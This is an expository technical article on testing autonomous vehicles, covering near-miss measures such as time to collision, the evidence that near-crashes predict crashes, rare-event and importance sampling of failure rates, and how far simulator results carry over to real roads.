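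TTC is one of them, and *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023) calls it simple and effective for rear-end conflicts. For crossing paths, engineers often use post-encroachment time, which is the time between one road user leaving the area where the paths cross and the other entering it. For a pedestrian who walks at 1.5 m/s and clears the car's rear corner by 10 centimetres, post-encroachment time is 0.07 seconds, while TTC is infinite.

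Researchers define near misses differently. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) calls a run a near-crash if a measure based on time to collision falls to 0.5 seconds or less without a collision. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) instead requires a rapid evasive manoeuvre that approaches the limits of the vehicle. The time-based definition includes a pedestrian who walks right past the bumper without noticing the car, with no evasive manoeuvre, but it may exclude a driver who swerves violently and stays 3 metres clear, whom the 2010 definition may include.

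A near miss can also reflect good driving by the car under test. When Nishiyama and colleagues replayed near misses from their turning scene, the car under test was already yielding in many of them, and the other car turned without slowing down. They concluded that their test for avoidable collisions does not suit near misses, because a planner that is already driving safely does not need to prevent them.

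### Do near misses predict crashes?

The best evidence comes from naturalistic driving studies, in which ordinary people drive cars fitted with cameras and sensors. Guo, Klauer and colleagues analysed the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, which recorded 68 crashes and 760 near-crashes. They found that drivers with more near-crashes also had more crashes, by a factor of

$$e^{0.21}\approx 1.23$$

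for each additional near-crash. A driver with five more near-crashes than another would therefore have nearly three times as many expected crashes. This is a strong relation, though part of it may come from the fact that some people drive more than others and so have more of both.

They also compared the numbers of crashes and near-crashes under different conditions. Across types of weather, the two rose together almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.99 (a value of 1 means that one number can be calculated exactly from the other). A high value is expected here, because most driving takes place in ordinary weather and so most events of any kind do too. But the ratio of crashes to near-crashes changed with traffic density, road surface and road curvature, so a single conversion factor would be wrong for at least some conditions.

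Crashes and near-crashes often differed in whether the driver reacted. Drivers reacted in 95% of near-crashes but only 66% of crashes. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, they reacted in all 377 near-crashes but in just 5 of 14 crashes. Part of this difference follows from the definition of a near-crash, which requires someone to take evasive action. But the difference is still a reason to doubt that the ratio of crashes to near-crashes among human drivers applies to self-driving cars, which can fail to react for other reasons. A person may crash after looking away for two seconds, while a planner may fail to brake because its predictor forecasts that a bus will keep moving. For self-driving cars, the share of close calls that become crashes could be lower or higher than for people.

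When Guo, Klauer and colleagues added near-crashes to their crash data, the estimated effect of each risk factor became more precise but was always smaller than the estimate from crashes alone. They call such estimates conservative, because a factor that still stands out is at least as dangerous as it appears. But when someone has to decide whether a car is safe enough, an estimate that is too low could lead them to accept a car that is too dangerous.

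Later studies of naturalistic data are divided. *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* applied two statistical methods to the same 100-Car data and found with both a "severe discrepancy" involving near-crashes in which a car almost struck the one ahead, the kind of event for which TTC should work best. The paper also raised concerns about how researchers select near-crashes, since this step can introduce bias before any analysis begins.

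*Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) reports that a larger American project, the Second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), recorded about 2,000 crashes and 7,000 near-crashes. That is 3.5 near-crashes per crash, compared with 11 in the 100-Car study. The difference may come from the drivers, the definitions or the detection methods, but anyone converting near-crashes into crashes has to choose between the two ratios. For 1,000 near-crashes, the SHRP 2 ratio implies about 286 crashes and the 100-Car ratio about 89.

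*Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026), from the National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence, is more favourable. Researchers rated the severity of 2,000 SHRP 2 near-crashes by hand and compared them with crashes and ordinary driving. The report concludes that near-crashes are a validated alternative for studying events of moderate and high severity, but it leaves extreme crashes, which matter most in a safety argument, to future research. Near-crashes are also hard to rate because there is no impact to measure, as the centre's earlier report *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity* (2024) notes.

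Hard braking gives a much larger sample. In *From Lagging to Leading*, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) used data from Google's Android Auto to compare hard braking with police-reported crashes on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,500 in Virginia. Segments with more hard braking had more crashes in both states, even after allowing for road type, number of lanes and ramps. The relation was statistically significant in both, but the coefficient was more than ten times as large in Virginia (0.23) as in California (0.02). If the model uses natural logarithms, as is usual, twice as much hard braking goes with 17% more crashes in Virginia and 1.4% more in California.

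Li, Shahane and colleagues illustrate the result with a freeway merge in California that had more than 80 crashes in ten years and over 70 times the state's average rate of hard braking on freeways. But in their model, 70 times as much hard braking goes with only about 9% more crashes there, while a ramp multiplies the crash rate by about 3.5, so the ramp explains this merge's crashes far better than the hard braking does. The researchers suggest that local traffic, roads and driving habits may account for the difference between the states. They also acknowledge that the braking data cover a recent month, while the crash data cover several earlier years.

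Near misses and crashes tend to occur together in these studies, but the studies give different estimates of how many crashes a given number of near misses implies. They also compare human drivers, roads and conditions. A dangerous road causes both hard braking and crashes, but a car that brakes hard more often than another on the same road is not necessarily more dangerous, because it may be the one that avoids crashes.

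### Extrapolating from near misses to crashes

Extreme value theory can turn near misses into a probability of a crash without a fixed ratio. Engineers look at how quickly close calls become rarer as they get closer, and extend the trend to the point of contact. Suppose a tester collects all encounters with a TTC below 1.5 seconds, and $y$ is the amount by which an encounter falls below that threshold. The theory suggests that far enough into the extremes, the share of encounters beyond $y$ follows

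$$\Pr(Y>y)=\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ the shape of the tail. At $\xi=0$, the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$. A collision has a TTC of zero, so its probability is the value at $y=1.5$.

The shape has a huge effect on the result. With an invented scale of 0.3 seconds, the formula gives:

| Shape $\xi$ | Near misses with a TTC below 0.9 seconds | Collisions per 10,000 near misses |
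|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 16% | 173 |
| 0 | 14% | 67 |
| −0.1 | 11% | 10 |
| −0.2 | 8% | 0 |

A tester with 100 near misses would expect 14 of them below 0.9 seconds if the shape parameter is 0 and 11 if it is −0.1. Chance could easily produce that difference, but the numbers of collisions predicted from the two values differ by a factor of nearly seven. At −0.2, the formula makes a collision impossible, which is implausible given that the data are near misses.

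*Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection in general terms. It argues that extreme value methods rely on strong assumptions about the tail that are hard to verify. It also argues that surrogate measures are reliable for ranking the severity of encounters but not for quantifying absolute risk, since many encounters with a TTC below 1.5 seconds end safely. The paper promotes its own research programme, in which simulations would generate and explain near misses, but the objection doesn't depend on that programme, and the arithmetic above supports it.

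Researchers have begun to apply these methods to data from automated vehicles. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes work by Anis and colleagues. In 2025, they calculated time to collision in two dimensions from the vehicles' perception data and estimated crash risk in real time on six networks of main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. In 2026, they extended the method to whole road corridors and added near misses with roadside infrastructure. The estimates are of crash risk on those roads, and they don't establish whether automated vehicles with more near misses go on to crash more often. A developer would need to know this before using near misses as a safety score.

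### Using near misses to find failures

A tester can also use near misses more modestly, as places to search. Naziri, Stocco and colleagues (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, a paper for the software engineering conference ICSE 2026, present a tool called Foresee that takes simulations without a failure and looks for moments when one nearly happened. It works in three stages:

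1. **Forecast.** The tool finds road users that came near the ego vehicle and checks whether their paths crossed its own. If they did not, it slightly changes the ego vehicle's speed and turning rate and checks whether the two would then have come within a set distance. It ranks the resulting moments by risk.
2. **Clip.** It cuts out a few seconds before and after each of the riskiest moments.
3. **Change.** It creates four variants of each clip, in which it swaps the nearest road user for a different model or gives it a random steering angle, and runs them.

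Naziri and colleagues tested two learned driving systems, InterFuser and TransFuser, in CARLA. They compared Foresee with clips from random moments and with SelfOracle, an earlier failure predictor. SelfOracle uses a neural network that compresses and reconstructs camera images, and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of an unfamiliar and possibly risky situation. The table gives the average number of collisions over three repetitions, with ten-second clips and up to four risky moments per route:

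| Driving system | Random moments | SelfOracle | Foresee |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| InterFuser | 32.7 | 65.0 | 93.7 |
| TransFuser | 20.7 | 23.3 | 28.3 |
| Both | 53.3 | 88.3 | 122.0 |

Across both systems, Foresee exposed 128.70% more failures than random selection and 38.09% more than SelfOracle. Most of this advantage comes from InterFuser, where the increases were 186.69% and 44.09%. For TransFuser, they were 37.06% and 21.38%, and Naziri and colleagues describe the effect compared with random selection as very small. These results also use the settings that gave Foresee its best failure rate on InterFuser.

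Foresee did well because it forecast paths, not just because it looked at nearby road users. When a simpler version selected road users by proximity alone, InterFuser had 0.09 collisions per risky moment, compared with 0.34 with the full method. For TransFuser the figures were 0.09 and 0.16, though the simpler version found more collisions in total (34 against 28) because it tried more than twice as many moments. This comparison doesn't quite test miss distance, because the simpler version took everyone who came within a fixed radius in order of appearance instead of trying the closest encounters first.

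In a separate analysis, Naziri and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which encounters would lead to a failure after such changes, using only the smallest time to collision (TTC), the distance and the relative speed. Just 12% to 41% of the encounters it flagged led to one, depending on the scenario. A tester who altered only the closest calls would have missed some failures, which came from encounters with a TTC above 30 seconds or a distance of more than 80 metres.

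An exhaustive search on InterFuser gives a sense of how many collisions Foresee missed. The researchers altered the simulation around every second of every route, using ten-second clips, and found 233 collisions, while Foresee found 40% as many. The clips in the exhaustive search overlap, so some of the 233 may be versions of the same collision. Foresee found 14.6 collisions per hour of computing, compared with 3.5 for the exhaustive search.

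These results are good evidence that near misses help a tester find failures, but much weaker evidence that near misses measure risk. Even around the moments that Foresee ranked as riskiest, only 6.7% of the altered runs ended in a collision, compared with 2.9% around random moments. Both percentages depend on the changes the tool makes. Naziri and colleagues call these changes conservative, but the random steering angle can take any value the simulator accepts, so some of the altered vehicles may have swerved into the ego vehicle. About three quarters of Foresee's collisions were sideways ones with other vehicles, and the researchers counted them without checking whether the ego vehicle could have avoided them.

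In a further test with Apollo, 21 of the 30 new failures were collisions with objects such as walls, poles and benches. When another vehicle edged into Apollo's lane, the planner made the car swerve sharply. The car then began to wobble, and in many cases it left the lane and hit something at the roadside. The tester found the fault through the near miss with the other vehicle, but the gap between the two vehicles would not have measured the harm.

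## From failures found to a failure rate

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, ran a simulated self-driving car on a two-lane highway. It crashed about once in 310 runs when the other vehicles had learned to provoke crashes, and about once in 6.3 million runs when they drove as people normally do. Only the second figure is a failure rate, because the first depends on how well the other vehicles learned to provoke crashes.

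An adversarial search raises the share of failing runs because it picks disturbances that lead to failures and, once it finds a failure, tends to produce more of the same kind, as AST did when 88% of its runs made the flight management system's predictor fail. The share still helps measure cost. Warner and colleagues calculate that AST spent about 2 cents of computing on each collision of the truck planner, and the diffusion-based sampler about 52 cents. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) treats finding failures and estimating a rate as different objectives, because finding failures requires scenarios that reveal many distinct failures.

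### Random testing without a failure

The simplest way to estimate a rate is to draw disturbances at random from the probability model and count the failures. If there are none, the rate may still be above zero. With a failure rate of $r$ per run, the chance of $n$ independent runs without a failure is $(1-r)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $r$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-r)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad r\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

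since $\ln(1-r)\approx -r$ when $r$ is small.

The commercial truck planner had no collisions in 2,000 random runs, so its collision rate under the assumed sensor errors is below 0.15%, or 1 in about 670 cut-ins. That is a weak result for a truck. A planner that collided once in every 1,000 cut-ins would have a 14% chance of passing the same test. The runs also have to be independent, because repeating one run 2,000 times with the same disturbances gives no more evidence than running it once.

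Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to miles on the road. In 2013, 32,719 people died in US traffic, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, they would have to drive without a single death for

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})}\approx\frac{3.00}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles}.$$

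A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. One death during that time would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The choice of benchmark matters less, since using the 2015 rate of 1.12 deaths per 100 million miles, given in RAND testimony, lowers the requirement only to 267 million miles. Testing an injury rate takes far fewer miles because injuries are more common. At a benchmark of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough.

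Measuring the death rate takes far more driving than setting a limit on it. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the rate to within 20% would require the cars to cause $(1.96/0.2)^2\approx 96$ deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years for the same fleet. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that mileage estimates from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo use the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection does not affect the estimate of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula above, and the Gaussian is accurate enough for 96 deaths.

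Simulated runs are cheaper than road miles, but the same formula determines how many are needed to estimate a failure rate. Estimating a rate $r$ with a relative standard error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/(r\varepsilon^2)$ random runs. For a failure with a probability of one in a million per run and a relative standard error of 10%, that is about 100 million runs.

### Weighting the runs

Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing dangerous disturbances more often than they occur and correcting for it afterwards. As before, $p(x)$ is the probability of a sequence of disturbances under the model. Let $q(x)$ be its probability in the test, and let $I(x)$ equal 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't. Then

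$$P_{\text{fail}}=\sum_x p(x)\,I(x)=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,I(x).$$

The first sum is the average of $I$ over ordinary runs. The second is the average of $I$ multiplied by the weight $w(x)=p(x)/q(x)$, over runs drawn by the test. A tester who has made $N$ such runs can therefore estimate the failure rate as

$$\hat P_{\text{fail}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}w(x_i)\,I(x_i).$$

For example, a sensor fault that hides a stopped car might have a probability of one in a million per run and always cause a collision, while nothing else does. The test draws this fault half the time, so its weight is $10^{-6}/0.5=2\times10^{-6}$. If 500 of 1,000 runs end in a collision, the estimate is

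$$\frac{500\times 2\times10^{-6}}{1{,}000}=10^{-6},$$

which is the correct rate, although half the runs failed. If the test happened to draw the fault 480 times, the estimate would be 0.96 in a million. The standard error is about 3%, and random sampling would need a billion runs to match it.

To calculate the weights, the tester must know how probable each run was in the test. A search that is still learning keeps changing these probabilities, so testers usually let it finish learning, fix its probabilities and then draw a new set of runs.

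Long sequences are harder to weight, because the weight of a run is the product of the ratios at every step. If a test doubles the probability of what happens at each of 100 steps, the run's weight is $2^{-100}$, or about $10^{-30}$. A few runs with much larger weights may then determine nearly the whole estimate.

### When the test misses a kind of failure

If the example had a second fault, with a probability of ten in a million, that also always caused a collision, the true rate would be 11 in a million. If the test never draws this fault, the estimate stays at one in a million, with the same standard error of 3%. More runs would reduce the standard error without correcting the estimate.

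To avoid this, Feng and colleagues require $q(x)$ to be above zero wherever a crash is possible, but in practice that is not enough. If the test draws the second fault once in 100,000 runs, its weight is $10^{-5}/10^{-5}=1$. In 1,000 runs there is a 99% chance that the fault never appears, and the estimate is again one in a million. In most of the remaining cases it appears once, and the estimate jumps to about 1,001 in a million. The average over many repetitions is correct, but the estimate from almost any single test is too low by a factor of 11 or too high by a factor of 91.

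Some methods limit this problem without solving it. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which estimates error rates of language models, mixes the dangerous distribution with the ordinary one. If a tenth of the runs come from ordinary conditions, no weight can exceed 10. The second fault can then be drawn, but those 100 ordinary runs would still have only a 0.1% chance of including it.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a guaranteed limit on its error for a finite number of runs. Guarantees of this kind get weaker as the largest possible weight grows. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool for them, limits the error with 95% confidence to

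$$w_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2N}}.$$

With 1,000 runs and a largest weight of $2\times10^{-6}$, the limit is about 9% of the estimated rate. With a largest weight of 1, the limit is 0.043, so the tester can say only that the rate is below about 4%. This is less misleading than reporting a rate of one in a million with an error of 3%, but it is of little use. The tester must also know the largest weight in advance, including the weights of failures that no run has produced.

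### Three estimates for highway driving

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, rebuilt about 2 km of Interstate 80 in California and put the ego vehicle among five others. They trained neural networks to imitate drivers recorded on that road, and varied the vehicles' starting positions, speeds and driving styles. The cross-entropy method then learned to draw the more dangerous of these variations more often. A dangerous event was a time to collision (TTC) below a threshold. For a driving policy based on lidar, they estimated these numbers of events per million runs, with standard errors:

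| TTC threshold | 1.3 million ordinary runs | 100,000 weighted runs | 100,000 ordinary runs |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.14 s | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 20 ± 14.1 |
| 0.15 s | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 66.1 ± 15 | 100 ± 31.6 |
| 0.19 s | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,320 ± 115 |
| 0.20 s | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,640 ± 140 | 1,850 ± 136 |

Weighting helps with the rarest events but makes no real difference at 0.20 seconds. The comparison also leaves out the 500,000 runs used for learning (100 rounds of 5,000). If O'Kelly and colleagues had spent all 600,000 runs on ordinary sampling, the standard error at 0.14 seconds would have been about 4.5, half the weighted estimate's. The method did better on a second policy, which used camera images. Learning took only 20,000 runs, and 50,000 weighted runs gave 59 ± 18 events per million at a threshold of 0.22 seconds, compared with 113 ± 46 from the same number of ordinary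 runs.

Across the two policies, the weighted estimate is lower than the best ordinary estimate at seven of eight thresholds. Rarely sampling some kinds of dangerous event from the learned distribution would explain this. It could also be chance, since the thresholds share the same runs and only two of the gaps are larger than twice their standard error.

Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, tested OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system from the company Comma AI. They used the simulator CARLA, again with five other vehicles, and also varied the weather. To estimate the failure rate they used multilevel splitting, which needs no weights:

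1. Run a sample of ordinary traffic and sort the runs by their lowest TTC.
2. Set a threshold that separates off the more dangerous runs, and note their share.
3. Discard the safer runs and replace them with copies of the dangerous ones. Vary the copies at random, in line with the probabilities of ordinary traffic, but keep them below the threshold.
4. Repeat with a lower threshold until it reaches the failure event, then multiply the shares.

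If a tenth of the runs pass each of four thresholds, the failure rate is $0.1^4$, or 1 in 10,000. The miss distance therefore both guides the search and enters the estimate, which multiplies the shares of runs below each threshold. For a failure with a probability of 1 in 100 million instead of 1 in 10,000, random sampling needs 10,000 times as many runs for the same relative precision, while splitting in theory needs about four times as many. But splitting can overlook a kind of failure too, if none of the early dangerous runs resembles it.

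Norden and colleagues counted a time to collision below 0.1 seconds as a failure and found a rate of about 1 in 10,000 runs. Their method's estimates had up to ten times less variance than those from ordinary sampling, but ordinary sampling was more efficient for events more common than about 1 in 1,000. They checked the results against roughly 160,000 ordinary runs. At this rate, those runs would contain about 16 failures, so the reference estimate has a standard error of about 25%.

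Norden and colleagues also convert the rate to 1 failure in 1,250 miles, since a run lasts up to 10 seconds at about 20 m/s. In every run, six vehicles start close together, in weather drawn from a distribution that the researchers chose. The simulated car had no driver monitoring and lacked the radar that most cars with OpenPilot have. The figure applies to this scenario rather than average driving, so comparing it with a crash rate from public roads would be a mistake.

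Feng and colleagues reduced the number of runs the most. In their simulations, the vehicles around the self-driving car drive normally except at selected moments, when one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre with a learned probability. At all other moments $p$ and $q$ are equal, so their ratio is 1, which keeps the product of ratios manageable. They needed about 91,000 runs on average to estimate the crash rate to within 30% with 90% confidence, compared with 190 million in ordinary traffic.

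Feng and colleagues have better evidence that their weighted rate is correct than most such studies do, because they also ran 234 million tests in ordinary traffic. Those tests must have contained about 37 crashes, enough to check the total rate roughly. They also report agreement for each of four types of crash, but 37 crashes are too few to check each type well. If a type made up 2% of all crashes, there would be a 47% chance that the ordinary tests contained none of that type.

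When the vehicles were trained in a different way, with the policy collecting its own training data, crashes became more frequent during training, but the resulting estimate of the crash rate was too low. Without the ordinary tests, the extra crashes might have been mistaken for progress.

No such reference exists for their tests with a real car. They drove a Lincoln equipped with the open-source system Autoware on two test tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic, and reached the same precision after 156 and 117 tests. Reaching it with ordinary traffic would have required over 20 million tests on each track. The calculated precision accounts only for the kinds of crash that occurred. If another kind occurred in 1% of tests, there would be a 31% chance of never seeing it in 117 tests.

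### Sampling from the distribution of failures

Recent work aims to produce failures in the proportions in which they would occur. This failure distribution is

$$p(x\mid\text{fail})=\frac{p(x)\,I(x)}{P_{\text{fail}}}.$$

The distribution of failures would also be ideal for importance sampling, because every run would fail and have the same weight, $P_{\text{fail}}$. But the tester would have to know $P_{\text{fail}}$ already to calculate that weight. A perfect sample of failures shows which kinds are common among failures, but not how often the car fails. A car that fails every day could produce the same sample as one that fails once in a century.

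Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained diffusion models to generate sensor errors that make a car collide at a four-way intersection. The ego vehicle enters from the south, and one other car may come from any direction. At each of 23 steps, the model chooses errors in the other car's measured position and velocity. To have something to compare the models with, they ran ordinary simulations on a computer cluster for three weeks. A follow-up, Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, gives the share of generated runs that ended in a collision, and a score from 0 to 1 for how much of the variety of real failures they covered:

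| Other car comes from | Ordinary runs | Collisions | Collisions per million ordinary runs | Generated runs with a collision | Coverage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| South | 707.2 million | 1,028 | 1.5 | 21.3% | 0.80 |
| West | 50 million | 1,083 | 22 | 0.9% | 0.43 |
| East | 11 million | 1,017 | 92 | 1.6% | 0.78 |
| North | 2.5 million | 1,892 | 757 | 0.5% | 0.90 |

In the ordinary runs, cars from the north are the most dangerous and cars from the south the least, by a factor of about 500. The shares of generated collisions give the reverse order, so a tester who read them as failure rates would be misled about which cars are the most dangerous.

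A model can produce a higher share of failures but a worse sample of them. When the follow-up compressed each model into a much faster one, the share of collisions for cars from the north rose from 0.5% to 2.3%, but coverage fell from 0.90 to 0.20. The faster model was probably repeating a few common failures. Training one model for all four directions led to a similar problem, as collisions with cars from the north soon dominated the training data and the model missed collisions from the other directions.

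The faster models also supplied possible failures to a new planner, which tried to avoid them. Random testing could then measure the improvement directly. The new planner's collision rate corresponds to 11 collisions per 130,000 ordinary runs, compared with 29 for the original driving rule.

The samplers are therefore most useful for diagnosis. Warner and colleagues examined the nine collisions that their diffusion-based sampler found in 300 runs with the truck planner. In four, the truck would have needed to brake harder than its limit of 7 m/s², and they attribute the other five to the planner. Since the sampler is designed to draw from the failure distribution, a tester might infer that the planner's collisions under this error model split about evenly between the two kinds, though nine cases are too few for a reliable estimate. The tester still could not tell from these cases whether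 such collisions happen in 1 cut-in in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million.

### When the assumed probabilities are wrong

Even a perfect calculation gives the wrong failure rate if the assumed probabilities are wrong. In the first example, suppose the sensor fault really occurs ten times in a million runs instead of once. The correct weight would then be $2\times10^{-5}$, and the failure rate would be ten in a million. The 1,000 runs would not reveal the mistake, because the tester chooses how often to draw the fault and would still see 500 collisions.

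When there are several kinds of failure, the effect of a wrong probability on the total failure rate depends on which probability is wrong. The two faults in the earlier example, at one and ten in a million, give a total of 11 in a million. That total rises to 20 in a million if the rarer fault is ten times as common as assumed, and to 101 in a million if the more common fault is.

Much smaller errors in the model can also change the rate more than tenfold. Suppose a collision requires a sensor error above four standard deviations, which has a probability of about 3 in 100,000 under a bell curve. If the real standard deviation is 25% larger, the same error is 3.2 standard deviations, and its probability is about 22 times as high. Errors in the model also multiply over a sequence of disturbances. If each of 100 disturbances is 10% more likely than in the model, the sequence is nearly 14,000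 times as likely.

At the intersection, the overall rate depends on where the other car comes from. If all four directions are equally common, the ordinary runs imply 218 collisions per million, 87% of them with cars from the north. If only a tenth of the cars came from the north and the rest came equally from the other directions, the rate would fall to about 110 per million. The sensor noise level is not based on a measured sensor either. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues chose it "to ensure a reasonable failure rate", which is sensible for comparing samplers but means that we can't infer anything about real cars from the rates.

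O'Kelly and colleagues accept that the probability they estimate is meaningful only to the extent that the distribution of ordinary traffic can be estimated, and Norden and colleagues add that no search algorithm can correct for unrealistic models of human behaviour. Both argue, correctly, that the search still finds dangerous scenarios when the distribution is wrong, but this justifies using the method only to find failures, not to measure their rate.

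Testers can at least calculate how much the assumptions affect the estimate. If they keep the records of all runs, they can replace $p(x)$ with another model and recompute the weights without a new simulation. They can then report a range, such as one to ten collisions per million runs, instead of a single figure. This works only if the original runs include enough of those that matter under the new model.

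Comparing two planners under the same assumptions avoids some of the problem, since an error that affects both equally doesn't change their ranking. But planners often fail in different ways. Suppose an old planner fails only when a pedestrian runs, with an assumed probability of four in a million, and a new one fails only when a cyclist swerves, with an assumed probability of two in a million. The new planner looks twice as safe, but if swerving cyclists are ten times as common as assumed, it fails five times as often as the old one.

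## How far simulator results carry over to the road

Even with the right probabilities, a failure rate from simulation is wrong if the simulated car fails where a real one would not, or succeeds where a real one would fail. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls the first error a false alarm and the second false confidence. A false alarm wastes engineers' time, because they search the car for a fault that is in the simulator. False confidence is more dangerous, because engineers don't look for a failure that never appeared in simulation.

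### Four sources of error

The first source is sensor rendering, the artificial camera images and depth measurements that the driving software receives. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared a small model car on indoor tracks with a simulated copy. They tested a neural network that steers directly from camera images, and a modular system that detects obstacles with a depth sensor and then plans a path. In a third kind of test, the real car drove with virtual objects blended into its real sensor data. The table shows how many runs ended in a crash or off the track:

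| Driving system and track | Real car | Simulation | Real car, blended data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Camera network, familiar room | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, familiar room | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The first row shows a false alarm. The network was trained on real images, and with simulated ones it left the track while avoiding an obstacle. The other two rows show false confidence. When Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the modular system the exact positions of the obstacles, the real car also completed all eight runs, so its failures on the road came from perception errors that the simulator left out. The samples are small, and chance could more easily explain the second row than the first. On an easier layout, both systems completed every run in every kind of test, so testing only there would not have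 exposed the difference.

Vehicle dynamics are the second source. The simulated car turned with an average radius of 0.98 metres in both directions, while the real one needed 1.14 metres to the right and 1.79 metres to the left. A simulated car that turns too tightly can get around an obstacle that the real car would hit, or cut a corner that the real car would take safely. Errors can also partly cancel out. The simulated car's brakes were only about half as strong as the real car's, but the stopping distances were similar (0.16 metres in simulation and 0.18 in reality) because the simulated car was braking from 0.29 m/s instead of 0.43 m/s.

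A real car's software has to keep up with its sensors. Pham and colleagues explain that if a sensor delivers ten frames a second, the software drops any frame that takes more than 100 milliseconds to process. A simulator that pauses the traffic until the software is ready hides failures caused by such delays. One that runs in real time on an overloaded computer can cause delays that the car's own computer would not have, making the simulated car brake too late.

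The fourth source is the behaviour of other road users. Replayed traffic can't react to the car under test, so some of the simulated collisions are false alarms. Rule-based drivers can cause a test to miss real collisions if they always keep a safe distance and never get distracted. Chang and colleagues add that fixed rules struggle to capture how drivers negotiate a merge, so a planner that handles merges badly may pass the test.

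### Repeating a test in the same simulator

Software engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails with the same software. Huai, Chen and colleagues (*DeFT*, ICSE 2026) ran 6,158 generated scenarios ten times each with Apollo. In the first run, 658 scenarios ended in a collision. Each of the nine repeats reproduced between 564 and 598 of these collisions, and only 471 (72%) occurred in all ten runs. In one scenario, Apollo usually stopped behind a car waiting at a traffic light, but in 4 of 20 runs it cut the car off and hit it.

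Apollo's planner produces the same output whenever it gets the same input, so the variation came from its inputs. Apollo's modules run in parallel and exchange messages, and a small delay can change which message is the latest when the planner starts. DeFT records the messages, works out which ones the planner used and feeds them to it again. This reproduced 97% of about 231,000 plans exactly, while rerunning the whole scenario reproduced 0.5% on average. DeFT also reproduced the faulty plan behind each of the 658 collisions.

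This makes DeFT useful for checking whether a known planning fault is still there. But it is an open-loop test, so if a new planner brakes earlier, the next recorded input still places the car where the old planner drove it. A planner that no longer produces the faulty plan can therefore pass the test even if its new plan is unsafe.

Flaky tests also make repairs hard to judge. If a scenario ends in a collision in one run out of five, a patch that does nothing has an 80% chance of passing a single rerun. A developer would need to rerun the scenario 14 times to bring the chance that such a patch passes every run below 5%.

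Estimates of the rate of flaky tests vary widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports 1% to 5%, depending on the definition of a failure. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites work by Osikowicz and colleagues, who found that a third of driving scenarios in CARLA were potentially flaky.

The miss distance may change even if the verdict stays the same. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that positions in repeated CARLA runs differed from their average by up to 59 centimetres, which is more than the 0.5-metre threshold in the earlier near-miss example. The variation stayed within 1 centimetre only when the computer ran at no more than 75% of its capacity and the simulation stopped at the first collision. Such variation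 is a serious problem for AST with tree search, because replaying a list of seeds returns the simulation to the same state only if the simulator is deterministic.

### The same scenario in two simulators

Test results depend on which simulator is used. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) reran critical scenarios for a driver assistance system in two industrial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, and found that the safety verdicts often differed.

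In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) tested three lane-keeping systems and counted a failure as valid only if it occurred in all three of their simulators. On average, 47% of the failures found with a single simulator were valid. The share rose to 70% when the search ran every test in two simulators and favoured roads where the results agreed.

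Agreement among three simulators is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three may have the same flaw, such as lane markings that are too clean. A failure that occurs in only one simulator may also occur on the road if the other two leave out its cause.

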